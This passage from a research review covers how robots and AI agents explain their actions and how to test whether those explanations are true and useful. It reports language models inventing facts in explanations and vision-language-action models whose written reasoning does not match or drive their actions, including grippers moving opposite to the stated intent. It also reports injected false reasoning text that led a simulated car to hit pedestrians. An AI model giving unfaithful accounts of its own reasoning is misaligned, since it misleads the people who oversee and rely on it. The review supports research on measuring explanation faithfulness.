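The explanations also became less reliable as they became more specific. In Search states where the goal was still some way off, path-based explanations were right about the strategy in 90% of cases, the kind of goal in 75%, and the room in only 25%.

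The prompt encourages such guesses. One of its examples lists 32 facts from a path and explains why the engineer moved east. The expert's explanation uses one of those facts, that room (2, 2) contains rubble. It adds the engineer's position, which isn't listed but which the recorded state would confirm, and a possible goal, removing the rubble. The expert wrote "appears" and "may", so a careful reader can tell that the goal is an inference. A language model that learns from such examples will also infer goals, and its guesses need the same hedging.

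*Understanding Your Agent* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the work, reports how often the explanations contained invented facts or faulty reasoning. Depending on the situation, the rate was 0% to 15% with the path and 12% to 60% with only the current state. The path helps, but a robot that gives twenty explanations a day could still make such errors in two or three of them.

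The 2025 work also tested GPT-3.5, Llama 2 and Starling, and used GPT-4o to rank the explanations by comparing them with correct ones. Explanations from the path usually came first. One exception was GPT-4 on Pacman, where the explanation without a path was ranked most correct in 40% of cases and the one with a path in 32%. All four models that wrote explanations date from 2023 or earlier, and newer models may invent less. Newer models can also take far more samples of behaviour than the five that fitted into the first version's prompt, so explanations based on samples might now do much better.

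### Did the explanations help people?

The 2025 study had 29 participants, mostly university students. They watched an animation of an agent, predicted its next move, read an explanation and predicted again. The explanation came from a language model given the path, a language model given samples, a template that listed the path, or a human expert.

People predicted better with the path explanations in all three comparisons, with odds ratios of 14.2, 18.1 and 4.0. An odds ratio of 4.0 would raise a person's accuracy from 50% to 80%, and one of 14.2 would raise it from 50% to 93%. The main text and the appendix differ on which ratio belongs to which comparison.

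| Path explanation compared with | Main text | Appendix |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation from samples | 14.2 | 18.1 |
| Template | 18.1 | 4.0 |
| No explanation | 4.0 | 14.2 |

If the labels in the main text are right, the path explanations beat templates by more than they beat no explanation, which suggests that reading a template made predictions worse. If the appendix is right, templates helped a good deal. In both versions, explanations from samples look no better than no explanation. These inferences are rough because each odds ratio comes from a separate comparison. Still, anyone citing the study against templates should first find out which labels are correct.

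The researchers found no significant difference between path explanations and the expert's explanations. This is weak evidence that the two are equally good, because the comparison depends on only 16 cases in which a participant was right with one and wrong with the other.

Participants found the expert's explanations most helpful, followed by the path explanations and then the templates. In the two 2023 studies, with 32 and 40 participants, people had not preferred the expert's explanations. In 2025, participants showed no clear preference between explanations from the path and explanations from samples, although the samples led to much worse predictions. In interviews, some participants admitted that an explanation didn't match the agent's strategy but accepted it because it could have been true of another agent. A worker might excuse a wrong answer from the belt robot in the same way.

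Participants also marked the content they thought was invented, but their marks showed no significant relation to where the inventions really were. The odds ratio was 1.62, with a 95% confidence interval that works out to about 0.26 to 10. The researchers conclude that people can't reliably detect inventions, but the interval is so wide that people could still be fairly good at it. Given this uncertainty, nobody should count on listeners to catch inventions.

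In the November 2023 version, ten people also questioned the language model in a chat window. They found this helpful when the agent was unexpectedly searching, but not when it was rescuing, as they had expected it to. In an example from the first version, a user asks why the medic ignored a victim in room (2, 2). The model replies that either the observation missed the victim or the medic didn't take the victim into account. The recorded state would have shown which was true, so a program that lets users ask follow-up questions should give the language model the log as well as the path.

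### Facts from an ontology

A language model has less room to invent facts if it only has to shorten an already correct text. Olivares-Alarcos, Ahsan and colleagues (2026), in *Ontological grounding for sound and natural robot explanations via large language models*, tried this with a robot arm that works with a person to inspect metal cases for computer drives. The facts come from an ontology, a formal vocabulary of categories and relations with logical rules for drawing conclusions.

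The researchers recorded 18 runs of the task, each with 12 cases. For every run, a program stored the number of inspections, the total time and how often the robot was unsure and left a case to the person. Rules then compared the runs and classed each as typical or atypical. A value counts as typical if it lies in the shortest interval that contains at least 68% of the recorded values, and a run is typical if all three of its values are.

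An existing program turned the facts about each of the 153 pairs of runs into text. The result was accurate but hard to read, with phrases such as "is cheaper plan than and is shorter plan than". A language model with 20 billion weights, gpt-oss:20b, then rewrote the text, with instructions to shorten and simplify it while keeping the meaning. In the published example, it wrote "Plan X is cheaper, faster, shorter, and better than Plan Y", followed by the figures. Every claim in the new text can be traced to the old one. The original gave the time as 28.20 without a unit, and the model wrote "28.20 time units" rather than seconds or minutes.

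| Level of detail | Average words before | Average words after | Reading ease before | Reading ease after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 28 | 19 | 87 | 86 |
| Medium | 742 | 105 | 68 | 81 |
| High | 1,789 | 132 | 48 | 85 |

The Flesch score measures reading ease and rises as words and sentences get shorter. The gain is large, partly because the original texts were so hard to read. In one case the method failed, turning a 4,876-word text into a 941-word list that was even harder to read.

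The evidence that the meaning survived is much weaker. Olivares-Alarcos and colleagues counted how often each word appeared in each text and calculated how similar the counts were, which gave averages between 0.71 and 0.87 on a scale from 0 to 1. This measure ignores word order, so "Plan X is cheaper than Plan Y" and "Plan Y is cheaper than Plan X" would score 1. Tracing each claim from one text to the other would catch the reversal.

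The researchers haven't tested the explanations on users. The explanations compare whole runs, so they suit a question such as "Why did this batch take longer than the last one?" Explaining a single inspection would require the ontology to store the state and the rule behind that inspection.

### A language model that calls explanation tools

*TalkToAgent* uses a language model to choose what kind of explanation to give, whereas the designs described so far have that choice already made. This model, the coordinator, reads the question and picks a tool. The tools calculate attributions for the state variables, predict future rewards or simulate what would have happened under other actions. Another model, the explainer, puts the output into words. Three more write, check and repair code when a question needs it, for example when a user asks how a simple on-off controller would have done.

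The researchers tested the system on four connected water tanks. They wrote 90 questions and ran them ten times. With GPT-4.1 and a few examples in the prompt, the coordinator chose the right type of tool 97.5% of the time. The smallest model they tried reached 88.7%. Choosing the tool therefore looks like the easy part, at least for questions written with the tools in mind.

They tested the wording much less thoroughly, by reading a handful of answers themselves. The checking model covers the generated code and the simulated behaviour, but nothing checks the final text.

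In one published example, a user asks which variable contributed most to the controller's decision. According to the tool, the error in tank 2's level contributed +5.8 to the voltage of pump 1. The answer gives this number correctly but adds that the controller is adjusting pump 1 to correct tank 2. That purpose may well be right, since the controller's reward depends on the error, but it doesn't follow from the attribution, which only measures how much the error raised the voltage.

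The other user asks why the controller doesn't do the opposite for a while, to stop tank 1's level from first moving the wrong way. In the researchers' reading of the simulation, doing so reduced the problem in tank 1 but made it worse in tank 2. According to the answer printed in the supplement, however, it amplified the problem and destabilised both tanks, so an operator who read only that answer would miss the trade-off.

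Such errors can occur even when the calculation is correct, and a well-worded answer can still rest on a bad calculation. The researchers fixed a fault in their attribution code, which slightly changed the numbers, but the main part of the paper still shows an answer that the explainer wrote from the old numbers.

### Which to use

The belt robot should use templates. It needs only eight sentences, few enough for an engineer to write well. Templates are also available immediately, whereas Olivares-Alarcos and colleagues report informal timings of 10 to 20 seconds per explanation. A template also gives the same answer every time. *TalkToAgent*'s answers can vary between runs even with the same settings, so a technician who sees two different answers in the log can't be sure that the robot had two different reasons.

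A language model is worth using when the finding is too long to read out, as with the 32 facts about the engineer, or when people need to ask follow-up questions. Even then, the model can be limited to selecting and joining phrases that an engineer has approved.

Some researchers train the language model itself to explain better. *Translate Policy to Language* (2026) rewards the model using feedback from other AI models, and corrects for errors in that feedback with a mathematical model of how human judgements vary. Better predictions of what people will approve of are useful for style but a risky guide to content, because the participants at the disaster site gave similar ratings to explanations that helped them predict and explanations that didn't. The reward should therefore also depend on whether each claim can be traced to the finding.

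## Robots that act from camera images and large models

Suppose an engineer replaces the belt robot's controller with a large neural network that receives a camera image and the instruction "inspect the parts". The robot no longer has a list of state variables such as F, D and R to cite. A 640 by 480 pixel colour image contains 921,600 numbers, and none of them corresponds to a phrase like "out of reach". Changing one number at a time doesn't help, because a single pixel rarely changes the action, and the worker would learn nothing from hearing that that pixel was dark.

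An engineer can train separate programs to recognise nameable facts in the image and build explanations from those facts. The engineer can also train the network to generate a written explanation before each action.

### Recovering named facts from images

Sreedharan, Soni and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging the Gap*, explained actions in video games using facts that people had named, which they call concepts. A concept does the same job as a predicate, but a program learns the test from examples. One of their games was a version of Sokoban in which the player has to turn on a switch before pushing a box. Their method has six steps:

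1. Ask people which facts matter. Six students named 25 concepts, and the researchers kept 18.
2. Train a classifier for each concept, using images in which it is true and images in which it is false.
3. Take an alternative that a user suggests, such as pushing the box at once, and simulate it to find the first action that fails.
4. List the concepts that are false at that moment. Any of them could be the missing condition.
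5. Try the same action in nearby states. If it succeeds while a listed concept is false, cross that concept off.
6. Report a concept that remains, such as "the switch is on", as the missing condition.

If the alternative works but costs more, the program looks for a concept that raises the cost. In another version of Sokoban, pushing the box from a pink square costs 10 instead of 1.

Classifiers make mistakes, so the full method lowers a concept's probability instead of ruling it out at once. Evidence that an action requires a concept builds up faster when the concept is rarer. Ignoring classifier errors, if the concept is true in a fraction p of all states, each successful action with it present multiplies the odds that the action requires it by 1/p. Ten successes multiply the odds by 1,024 if p = 0.5, but only by 1.1 if p = 0.99. In one example from the game Montezuma's Revenge, the correct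 concept was so common that its probability reached only 0.51. The program still chose it because it had ruled out all the others.

The Sokoban classifiers were right more than 99% of the time, but the chance of at least one error in an image grows with the number of concepts. If errors were independent, 18 concepts at 99.46% accuracy would produce at least one error in about 9% of images. For the pink-square version, which had 32 concepts at 99.34%, the figure would be about 19%.

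In a user study, 23 students who received these explanations solved the switch puzzle in an average of 44 seconds. Another 25 students, who saw saliency maps that highlighted the switch along with other areas, took 134 seconds. The first group was faster partly because a sentence about the switch gives away the solution. The words helped people do the task themselves, which is different from helping them predict what a robot will do.

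The method explains why the alternative would fail rather than why the policy rejected it. To explain the belt robot's choice, an engineer could keep the classifiers but change step 5 to check whether the policy *chooses* to inspect. The program would also have to report every remaining concept, not just one.

### What a missing concept costs

If the list of concepts doesn't include the switch, the search may rule out every concept on it. The program then reports that the list is incomplete, and someone can add to it.

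The error is more dangerous when the wrong concept remains in the list. In the earlier example, parts out of reach always lie in shadow. If the list contains "in bright light" but not "within reach", the program gives poor light as its reason for waiting, without warning.

Sreedharan and colleagues also mention earlier work on networks that choose actions using named concepts. One part of the network turns the image into concept values, and another chooses the action from those values alone. The explanation can then cite the values the policy received, but a missing concept now harms the robot's behaviour. Without a concept for "person near", the arm can't stop for a person. An engineer could add unnamed values to restore performance, but the named concepts would no longer fully account for the action.

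### Models that write a plan before they act

A vision-language-action model is a network trained first on images and text, mostly from the internet, and then on recordings of robots at work. It produces movements the same way it produces words, as symbols from its vocabulary. In OpenVLA, for example, each part of a movement, such as the sideways speed, has 256 possible values, each with its own symbol. The model takes an image and an instruction and outputs seven of these symbols, without any readable intermediate steps.

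Zawalski, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Robotic Control via Embodied Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, trained OpenVLA to write text before it outputs a movement. The model restates the task, writes a plan, picks the current step and gives a direction such as "move left". It then lists the gripper's position in the image and the names and positions of the objects it recognises. This slows the robot down, because the model has to produce about 350 symbols instead of 7.

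The people who steered the robots in the recordings had not written down their reasons, so the researchers used other programs to generate reasons. One described the scene, another located the objects, and a third worked out the robot's direction of movement from its next four recorded steps. The language model Gemini then wrote a plan and short reasons to fit those movements. The robot's model learned from these after-the-fact explanations. They may be sensible, but learning to write them doesn't ensure that the robot acts on them.

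With the extra text, a physical arm's success rate rose from 44% to 66% when the camera was in a familiar position and from 30% to 64% when it was in a new one. The text also helped the researchers diagnose faults. When the arm failed to pick up a screwdriver, the text showed that the model had labelled a hammer as the screwdriver. On the hardest tasks, success rose from 32% to 80% when a person could interrupt once with a correction, which ChatGPT worked into the text. But Zawalski and colleagues warn that the model could write one plan and carry out another.

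*Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) describes a later system that breaks a task such as sorting clothes into short steps, like moving the gripper left towards the clothes. The robot made more progress on multi-step tasks when it wrote these steps before acting, and people could read them to predict its next move.

Better performance alone doesn't show that a robot uses the reasoning it writes. *Training Strategies for Efficient Embodied Reasoning* (2025) reports that policies trained on written reasoning can keep the improvement when they skip the writing at run time. At least part of the benefit must come from the training.

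### A general language model as the policy

In *An Unexpected Robot Policy*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (September 2026) tested whether a general language model could control a robot without additional robot training. They gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra control of a simulated two-armed robot. At each turn, the model received three camera views, the gripper positions, 12 joint angles and a text history that included its own notes. It replied with a target for one or both grippers, and ordinary software planned the joint movements.

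Astra succeeded in 22.48% of 2,100 trials across 42 tasks. The best of 40 policies trained for robots averaged 19.34%, but those policies did not receive the task descriptions given to Astra. GPT-5.5, an earlier OpenAI model, succeeded in 0.88%. Astra did well on tasks that depend on understanding, such as arranging blocks by instruction, but succeeded in only 4% of trials on tasks that require precision.

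An explanation of Astra's actions can include the joint angles and gripper positions, which are ordinary state variables. Including what Astra recognised in the images requires either concept classifiers or Astra's own words. Astra's notes stay in its input, so they could affect later movements. Testing this would require changing a note, keeping everything else the same and comparing the next movement with the original.

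### Testing a stated reason

A robot's stated reason may match its action because the text helped produce the action, or because both came from the image without affecting each other. The network may also have determined the action internally and then generated a reason to fit it, even if the text appears before the robot moves.

In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) distinguish reasoning that improves performance from reasoning that reflects the decision. Their strict test of whether reasoning reflects the decision is to overwrite the model's written reasoning. If "keep lane" is changed to "turn right", the car must turn right even though the camera image still supports keeping the lane. They point out that the written reasoning can agree with the image and the action at every step and still have played no part in the decision.

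They also compared two versions of Alpamayo, a family of driving models from Nvidia, on 200 scenes. The version with additional training often predicted a better path even when an annotator judged that its text was no better, or was worse. This suggests that the text and the path are loosely connected, but only an experiment that changes the text can show whether it affects the path.

Recent studies do this in similar ways. A careful version has five steps:

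1. Record the image, the text and the action.
2. Feed the model its own text again. The action should stay the same, or the editing method itself is causing changes.
3. Reword the text without changing its meaning, and measure how much the action changes.
4. Reverse the meaning. Check whether the action changes by more than it did in step 3, and in the direction the new text calls for.
5. Restore the original input, remove the object named in the text from the image, and let the model write and act again.

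Editing the text and editing the image answer different questions.

| Action after editing the text | Action after removing the named object | Likely conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the new text | Changes | The text helps produce the action, and the object matters |
| Stays the same | Changes | The text doesn't produce the action, but it names something that matters |
| Follows the new text | Stays the same | The text steers the robot, but the object makes no difference |
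| Stays the same | Stays the same | The text probably just accompanies the action |

The second row is easy to misjudge. Suppose the belt robot writes "the part is out of reach, so I will wait", and it still waits after an engineer changes the text to "within reach". If the robot inspects the part once someone moves it closer, the original reason was useful, even though the text didn't control the arm. The last row is also easy to misjudge, because removing one object won't change the robot's action if another object would also have stopped it.

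### Results from driving models

In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) made both kinds of edit. They measured how far each edit moved the car's planned path on average, and subtracted the shift caused by a harmless rewording. For comparison, they also blanked the camera images.

| Model | Text deleted | Stated decision rewritten | Cameras blanked |
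|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 0.45 m | 0.20 m | 2.37 m |
| ORION | 0.18 m | −0.02 m | 2.41 m |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 0.22 m | 0.48 m | 3.24 m |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | 0.01 m | 0.64 m | 3.28 m |

Removing the text changed the output of AutoVLA and ORION more than changing its meaning did. Changing the meaning did affect Alpamayo-1.5's output, but even the largest shift was about a fifth of the shift from blanking the cameras.

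The researchers also checked whether each car's planned path ended on the side named in its unedited text. AutoVLA's path did in 187 of 202 scenes, but rewriting its text had little effect, which suggests that the text predicts the car's direction well but does little to cause it. Alpamayo-1.5's path matched in only 71 of 155 scenes, which is no better than guessing. The endpoint is a crude measure because a car that moves right to pass a truck may return to its lane, and a bend in the road can outweigh a small sideways move.

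When the researchers erased the named object from the images, the new text no longer mentioned it. This result is encouraging, but the test is not very demanding, since a model that simply describes the scene would pass it. In some cases the text changed but the path stayed nearly the same.

Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *VLADriveBench*, reached the same conclusion about ORION by another method. In simulated driving, ORION's text agreed with its actions 74% to 100% of the time, depending on the scene. The researchers then inserted text that ORION had written before braking into a scene with an empty road. This text shortened the distance ORION planned to cover in three seconds by an average of 0.437 metres. The text's meaning did not explain the effect, since the same words in random order shortened the distance by 0.429 metres, and the word "depicts" repeated over and over shortened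 it by 0.846 metres.

Alpamayo-1.5 did respond to the meaning of the text. On the empty road, text about a car ahead made it travel 20.1 metres less in 5.9 seconds. When the simulation contained a real obstacle and the researchers inserted text claiming that the road was clear, the vehicle hit a pedestrian near the kerb in all four trials and a pedestrian in the middle of the lane in three of four. It always stopped for a car blocking the lane. Without the false text, it had stopped every time.

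These effects are probably larger than they would be on real roads, because the simulator's images differ from those Alpamayo learned from. Text that steers the robot explains its actions better, but the results also show that a mistake in such text can cause an accident.

In *When Reasoning Helps Action*, Karnik, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested Alpamayo-1.5 in simulations built from real driving data. In one scene, the model wrote that it should accelerate because the light for going straight was green, although it was turning left. When the researchers replaced this with text about the yellow left-turn arrow, the car slowed down. They also built a program that steers the model towards correct text as it writes. The collision rate fell from 15.33% to 10.67% in 300 difficult scenes, but the smaller drop across all 888 scenes was not statistically significant.

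*CausalDriveBench* (2026) reports the opposite for the same model. Texts calling for emergency braking, a turn or rapid acceleration produced nearly identical paths whenever the model had either camera images or a record of the car's recent movement. The other three studies make it unlikely that Alpamayo-1.5 ignores its text altogether, and two of them used data similar to what the model was built for. The text probably has a modest effect, which clear visual evidence can override. Alpamayo-1.5 would fail Foutter and colleagues' strict standard.

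### Results from robot arms

Most of the evidence on robot arms comes from simulations of one model, DeepThinkVLA, which writes a new text before every ten steps of movement. Karnik and colleagues replaced its text in 100 episodes.

| Text given to the model | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Its own | 86% |
| Corrected | 89% |
| One type of claim reversed, such as "holding" to "not holding" | 87% to 91% |
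| Gibberish | 90% |
| None | 91% |

None of the differences is statistically significant. The edits changed the gripper's commands in about a fifth to a quarter of cases, but gibberish changed them about as often as reversed claims did.

In a larger set of episodes, the researchers compared stated intentions to grasp or release with what the gripper did next. The gripper moved as stated in 9.0% of cases, moved the opposite way in 14.9% and barely moved in the rest. The cases with little movement are weak evidence that the stated intentions were wrong, because the text may mention a grasp while the arm is still approaching the object. The opposite movements are more worrying, since a worker who read "release" would more often have seen the gripper close than open.

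Trinh, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions*, swapped the names of objects in the same model's text. They focused on ten tasks set in a single scene, where the image can't show which task the robot should do. The swaps reduced success from 97.3% to 76.5%. In one trial, the text named a box of cream cheese instead of the stove, and the arm picked up the box.

They also swapped the names in the instruction, which reduced success to 11.5%. When they kept the wrong instruction but supplied the text the model writes for the correct one, success rose to 59.3%. The text can therefore determine what the arm does, at least when nothing else identifies the goal.

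In three other sets of tasks, where the scene reveals more about the goal, swapping names in the text lowered performance by only 3.2 to 6.2 percentage points. Karnik and colleagues' 100 episodes were too few to detect such small drops reliably, so the two studies conflict less than they seem to. In Grant and colleagues' study, blank instructions also mattered mainly when the scene allowed more than one goal. An engineer who wants to know whether "I picked up the box because you asked for it" is true should therefore test the robot with several objects on the table that it could pick up.

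## Checking that the explanation is true and that it helps

An explanation has to be true of the robot and help the person who reads it. A reviewer should first check whether it is true, because that needs only the log and some runs of the policy, while testing whether it helps needs human participants.

The quickest check is to compare the answer with the log. If the robot explains a wait with "nothing was within reach" and the log shows 111, the answer is wrong and no further checks are needed. A match shows only that the cited facts are true. "I waited because my battery was at 80%" may match the log even if the battery level had no effect on the decision to wait. The other checks test whether the cited facts affected the action.

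### Fidelity, overall and for each action

Most explanations are based on a general rule or a surrogate. *ReShap* measures fidelity as the percentage of all states in which the surrogate agrees with the policy. This percentage can be high even if the surrogate fails on a rare action.

Suppose the belt robot inspects in 50 of 1,000 logged steps. The rule "I never inspect" is right about the other 950, so its fidelity is 95% even though it is useless. A reviewer should therefore count each action separately. In the log used for the table below, the state is 111 in 50 steps, 101 in 20 and 011 in 10, and nothing is within reach in the other 920.

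| Rule | Overall fidelity | Inspections it gets right | Waits it gets right | Predicted inspections that happen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I never inspect" | 95% | 0 of 50 | 950 of 950 | None predicted |
| "I inspect when something is within reach" | 97% | 50 of 50 | 920 of 950 | 50 of 80 |
| "I inspect when F, D and R are all true" | 100% | 50 of 50 | 950 of 950 | 50 of 50 |

The last column shows that three in eight of the inspections predicted by the rule about reach never happen, although the rule scores very well in the other columns. All 30 errors occurred in steps when the camera had recognised no part or the feed had stopped.

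Rare actions also provide few cases for testing a rule. If a rule gets all 50 inspection steps right, its true error rate on inspections could still be as high as about 6%, at 95% confidence. It could be higher if the 50 steps come from a handful of long inspections, because neighbouring steps have nearly the same state. The test steps should also be ones the program did not use to build the rule.

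Fidelity can't detect a rule that predicts correctly from the wrong variable, such as one that cites shadow when the policy responds to distance.

### Sufficiency

To test sufficiency, an engineer holds the cited variables at their logged values, varies all the others and counts how often the action stays the same. For example, the robot might explain its inspection in state 111 with "because something was within reach". The engineer keeps R at 1 and runs F and D through their four combinations. The robot inspects in 111 and waits in 101, 011 and 001, so the score is 25%.

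The score depends heavily on which states the engineer tries. If only 000, 100, 110 and 111 ever occur, R is true only in 111, and the same answer scores 100%. In the 1,000-step log, it scores 50 out of 80, or 62.5%.

All of these figures are correct. The worker can use the 100% to know what to expect as long as the belt behaves as it has so far, and the 25% shows that the policy has other conditions. But people mostly ask for reasons when something unusual has happened, so the sample has to include unusual states. It should cover every state that could occur, such as those after a feed stoppage or a camera fault, even if they aren't in the log. It should leave out states that can't exist, such as R = 1 with the part 95 centimetres away. When there are too many states to try them all, the engineer can test logged states and altered ones and report the two scores separately, because an average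 would depend on how many of each the engineer tried.

A score also needs a baseline. In state 110, the answer "I waited because the feed was on" scores 75%. But the robot waits in seven of the eight states, or 87.5%, so a running feed makes waiting *less* likely. The correct answer, "nothing was within reach", scores 100%. If the policy is partly random, even a complete answer will score below 100%. For example, if the robot inspects nine times out of ten in state 111, an explanation for inspecting there can score at most 90%.

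### Necessity

Sufficiency exposes missing conditions but not superfluous ones, because adding a fact to a sufficient answer never lowers its score. To find those, the engineer changes the cited variables and counts how often the action changes. For the inspection in state 111, the two tests give these results:

| Cited in the answer | Sufficiency | Changing one cited variable at a time |
|---|---|---|
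| R | 25% | The action changes |
| D and R | 50% | The action changes both times |
| F, D and R | 100% | The action changes all three times |
| F, D, R and "my battery was above half" | 100% | Changing the battery makes no difference |

The first two answers would pass the necessity test even though they leave out conditions, and the last would pass the sufficiency test even though it includes an unnecessary condition. Only the answer that cites F, D and R passes both tests.

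A variable that makes no difference when changed alone, like D or R in state 100, should get a second test before the reviewer rejects it. The engineer changes all such variables together, then restores their original values one by one. If the action still changes when a variable keeps its original value, that variable is unnecessary.

A wrong reason can also pass the necessity test when two things change together. For example, pushing a part closer may also move it out of the shadow, so the engineer has to vary the distance and the light separately.

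### Stability

Near-identical states should get the same explanation. To check this, an engineer copies a logged state many times, adds each sensor's normal level of noise to its reading, and keeps the copies in which the robot takes the same action. Stability is the share of those copies in which the explanation cites the same variables.

A low score needs a closer look before anyone calls it a fault. Suppose a part is out of reach at 95 centimetres and the camera's confidence is 0.79, just under the limit of 0.8. The robot would wait even if the confidence were above the limit, but its reasons would be different, so the explanation should change too. It should cite both the missing detection and the reach when the confidence is below the limit, but only the reach when it is above. The robot could usefully add that the confidence was close to the limit.

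An explanation is faulty if it changes while the policy's reasons stay the same. For example, two decision trees trained on two halves of the same log may test reach and detection in different orders, and so give different reasons for waiting in state 100. The reviewer should therefore also rebuild the explanation from different samples and compare the results.

Stability can't show that an explanation is right. "I waited because conditions were unsuitable" is stable, and so is any false reason the program gives every time.

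### Four ways to measure whether it helps

An explanation can pass all these checks and still be useless to the worker. Researchers measure usefulness in four main ways, each with its own weakness.

| Measure | Task for a worker at the belt | Common weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | Say whether the robot will inspect the next part | Always guessing "wait" is right 95% of the time |
| Fault finding | Say which sensor has failed, or what would fix it | The explanation may contain the answer |
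| Reliance | Decide whether to trust the robot or check the part by hand | A single figure can't distinguish justified from blind trust |
| Satisfaction | Rate the explanation from 1 to 7 | People can like a wrong explanation |

Satisfaction ratings are the easiest measure to collect. Gyevnar and Towers (2025) object in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning* that these ratings measure what users think of an explanation, not whether it works, and call for measures based on what people do. In the disaster-site study, for example, participants rated two kinds of explanation about equally, although one led to much worse predictions.

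A prediction test should include about as many states in which the robot inspects as states in which it waits, so that someone who always guesses the usual action is right only about half the time. Answers should also be scored against what the robot does, not what its surrogate does. *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (2025) describes a study in which 30 people with training in reinforcement learning inferred what a decision tree would do in Ms. Pac-Man. An answer counted as correct if it matched the tree. But the tree played better than the network it imitated, so the two must sometimes have acted differently, and a person could score 100% and still mispredict the network.

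Explanations can greatly help people find a program's faults. *Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs* (Rachum, Amitai and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment by Olson and colleagues (2021) with a program that played Space Invaders but could not see the position of its own ship. Non-experts looked at altered game states that would have made the program act differently. The share who identified the flaw rose from 57% to 90%.

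Rachum and colleagues plan to test whether an explanation helps someone repair the robot's program. In their design, a language model that writes code receives one explanation method and a program with a planted fault, such as a temperature sensor that reads 5°C too high. It can use the method repeatedly within a budget. The score is how well the repaired program performs. They plan to compare every method with having no method, which is a demanding baseline. In an earlier test they cite, no explanation method helped a language model make better predictions than it made without one. Their own design has no results yet. Even good results would show only that explanations help a language model, and a technician may need different help.

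### A scout robot with a faulty camera

*The Impact of POMDP-Generated Explanations on Trust and Performance in Human-Robot Teams* (Wang, Pynadath and Hill, 2016) reports one of the most informative experiments on reliance. Participants searched eight buildings in a simulated town. A robot scanned each building first and declared it safe or dangerous, then the participant decided whether to put on protective gear. Using the gear added about 30 seconds, but entering a dangerous building without it was fatal, and the team had to start again.

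The researchers recruited 220 people online and analysed 202, each of whom played three missions with one robot. Half of the robots were always right. The others had a faulty camera that sometimes missed gunmen, so they occasionally declared a dangerous building safe. Each robot gave one of four kinds of message:

- the verdict alone
- the verdict with the readings of the chemical sensor and the camera
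- the verdict with those readings and what the microphone had picked up
- the verdict with a confidence level, such as "I am 78% confident about this assessment"

The explanations made no significant difference with the perfect robot. With the faulty one, the averages were:

| | Verdict only | Two sensors | Three sensors | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missions completed | 52% | 43% | 94% | 97% |
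| Correct decisions | 72% | 74% | 87% | 92% |
| Trust in the robot's ability (1 to 7) | 4.31 | 4.28 | 6.07 | 6.15 |
| Stated understanding (1 to 7) | 3.66 | 4.46 | 5.71 | 5.51 |

The readings from two sensors accurately reported what the robot had sensed, but they did not help. When the camera reported no gunmen, participants couldn't tell whether the building was empty or the camera had failed. The microphone gave them a second reading to compare with the camera's, because unfriendly voices in an apparently empty building suggest a camera fault. The belt robot can offer the same kind of comparison in state 101 by saying, "I waited because I detected no part, although something is within reach," which gives a worker a reason to check the camera.

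How well people said they understood the robot was a poor guide to what they had learned. In the researchers' first analysis, the two-sensor message had only one significant effect: people felt they understood the robot better. They did not complete more missions, and the difference in felt understanding was no longer significant in the full analysis. Participants who heard only a confidence level also felt that they understood how the robot decided. They knew when to be careful, but the message contained nothing about how the robot worked, so they could not have identified a faulty part.

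How often people followed the robot's advice was no better as a measure. *Trust Calibration within a Human-Robot Team* (2016), a companion paper, reports that it had almost no correlation with how many missions they completed (r = 0.05). The robot was wrong only 16.7% of the time, so someone who always obeyed it would usually decide correctly but would eventually walk unprotected into a room with a gunman. Measuring reliance therefore requires two figures, how often people follow the robot when it is right and how often they follow it when it is wrong.

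The jump from 52% to over 90% is large, but the two successful messages came from a second round of the study, after the researchers had seen the two-sensor message fail. Also, all 18 people whose data were incomplete had received explanations, so the explanation groups may have kept the more diligent participants. The companion paper, which probably covers many of the same people, includes 18 of the roughly 25 people assigned to the faulty robot with three sensors. If the missing seven had failed every mission, the group would still have completed about 67%, so dropouts alone don't explain the gain over the verdict-only group.

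### Finding the fault and the remedy

Das, Banerjee and Chernova (2021), in *Explainable AI for Robot Failures*, tested what an explanation has to contain for a non-expert to help a robot that is stuck. Their simulated robot had to carry an object from a dining table to a kitchen counter. It could fail for six reasons, including that the object was hidden, missing or too far away. Participants first diagnosed six failures without help, then twelve more with one of these explanations or none:

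- the failed action, as in "Robot could not find the object"
- the failed action and its reason, such as that the object was hidden from view
- the failed action and the last step that had succeeded, such as scanning the table
- all three

The researchers recruited 80 people, excluded 10 who had made no mistakes without help, and measured how much the other 70 improved. Explanations that included the reason improved people's diagnoses significantly more than no explanation or one without the reason. They also improved people's choice of remedy compared with no explanation. Adding the last successful step helped too, and the explanation with all three elements did best overall. It was particularly useful for faults inside the robot, which the pictures did not show.

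These results are good evidence that explanations should cite the robot's state. A worker who reads "the part was out of reach" has some idea of what to fix, unlike one who reads only "I could not inspect." Choosing a remedy was a better test than diagnosing the cause, because participants had to work out the remedy themselves. For the diagnosis, they had just read that the object was hidden, so they could pick "hidden" as the cause with little thought.

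In a second study, a neural network trained on kitchen scenes generated explanations for failures in an office. Across ten versions of the network, the output matched the correct sentence about 82% of the time. The network sometimes confused "too far away" with "too close to other objects", which matters because a worker would respond differently to each fault.

The 41 participants diagnosed faults about equally well with the network's explanations and with handwritten ones. For choosing remedies, only the handwritten explanations were significantly better than none (p = 0.038, against p = 0.060 for the network's). Das and colleagues conclude that the two kinds worked equally well, but with 12 to 15 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a real difference. The researchers had also picked the version of the network that did best on the same 12 office scenes that participants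 then saw, so it may do worse on new ones.

### Trust that the explanation hasn't earned

People may trust a robot more simply because it gives reasons. Wang, Pynadath and Hill cite a study by Dzindolet and colleagues (2003) in which people were told, before using an automated aid, why it might make mistakes. The explanation mostly excused the mistakes and did not help people spot them, yet they trusted the unreliable aid more. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) cites work by Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020) showing that plausible but incorrect reasons can be used to manipulate trust.

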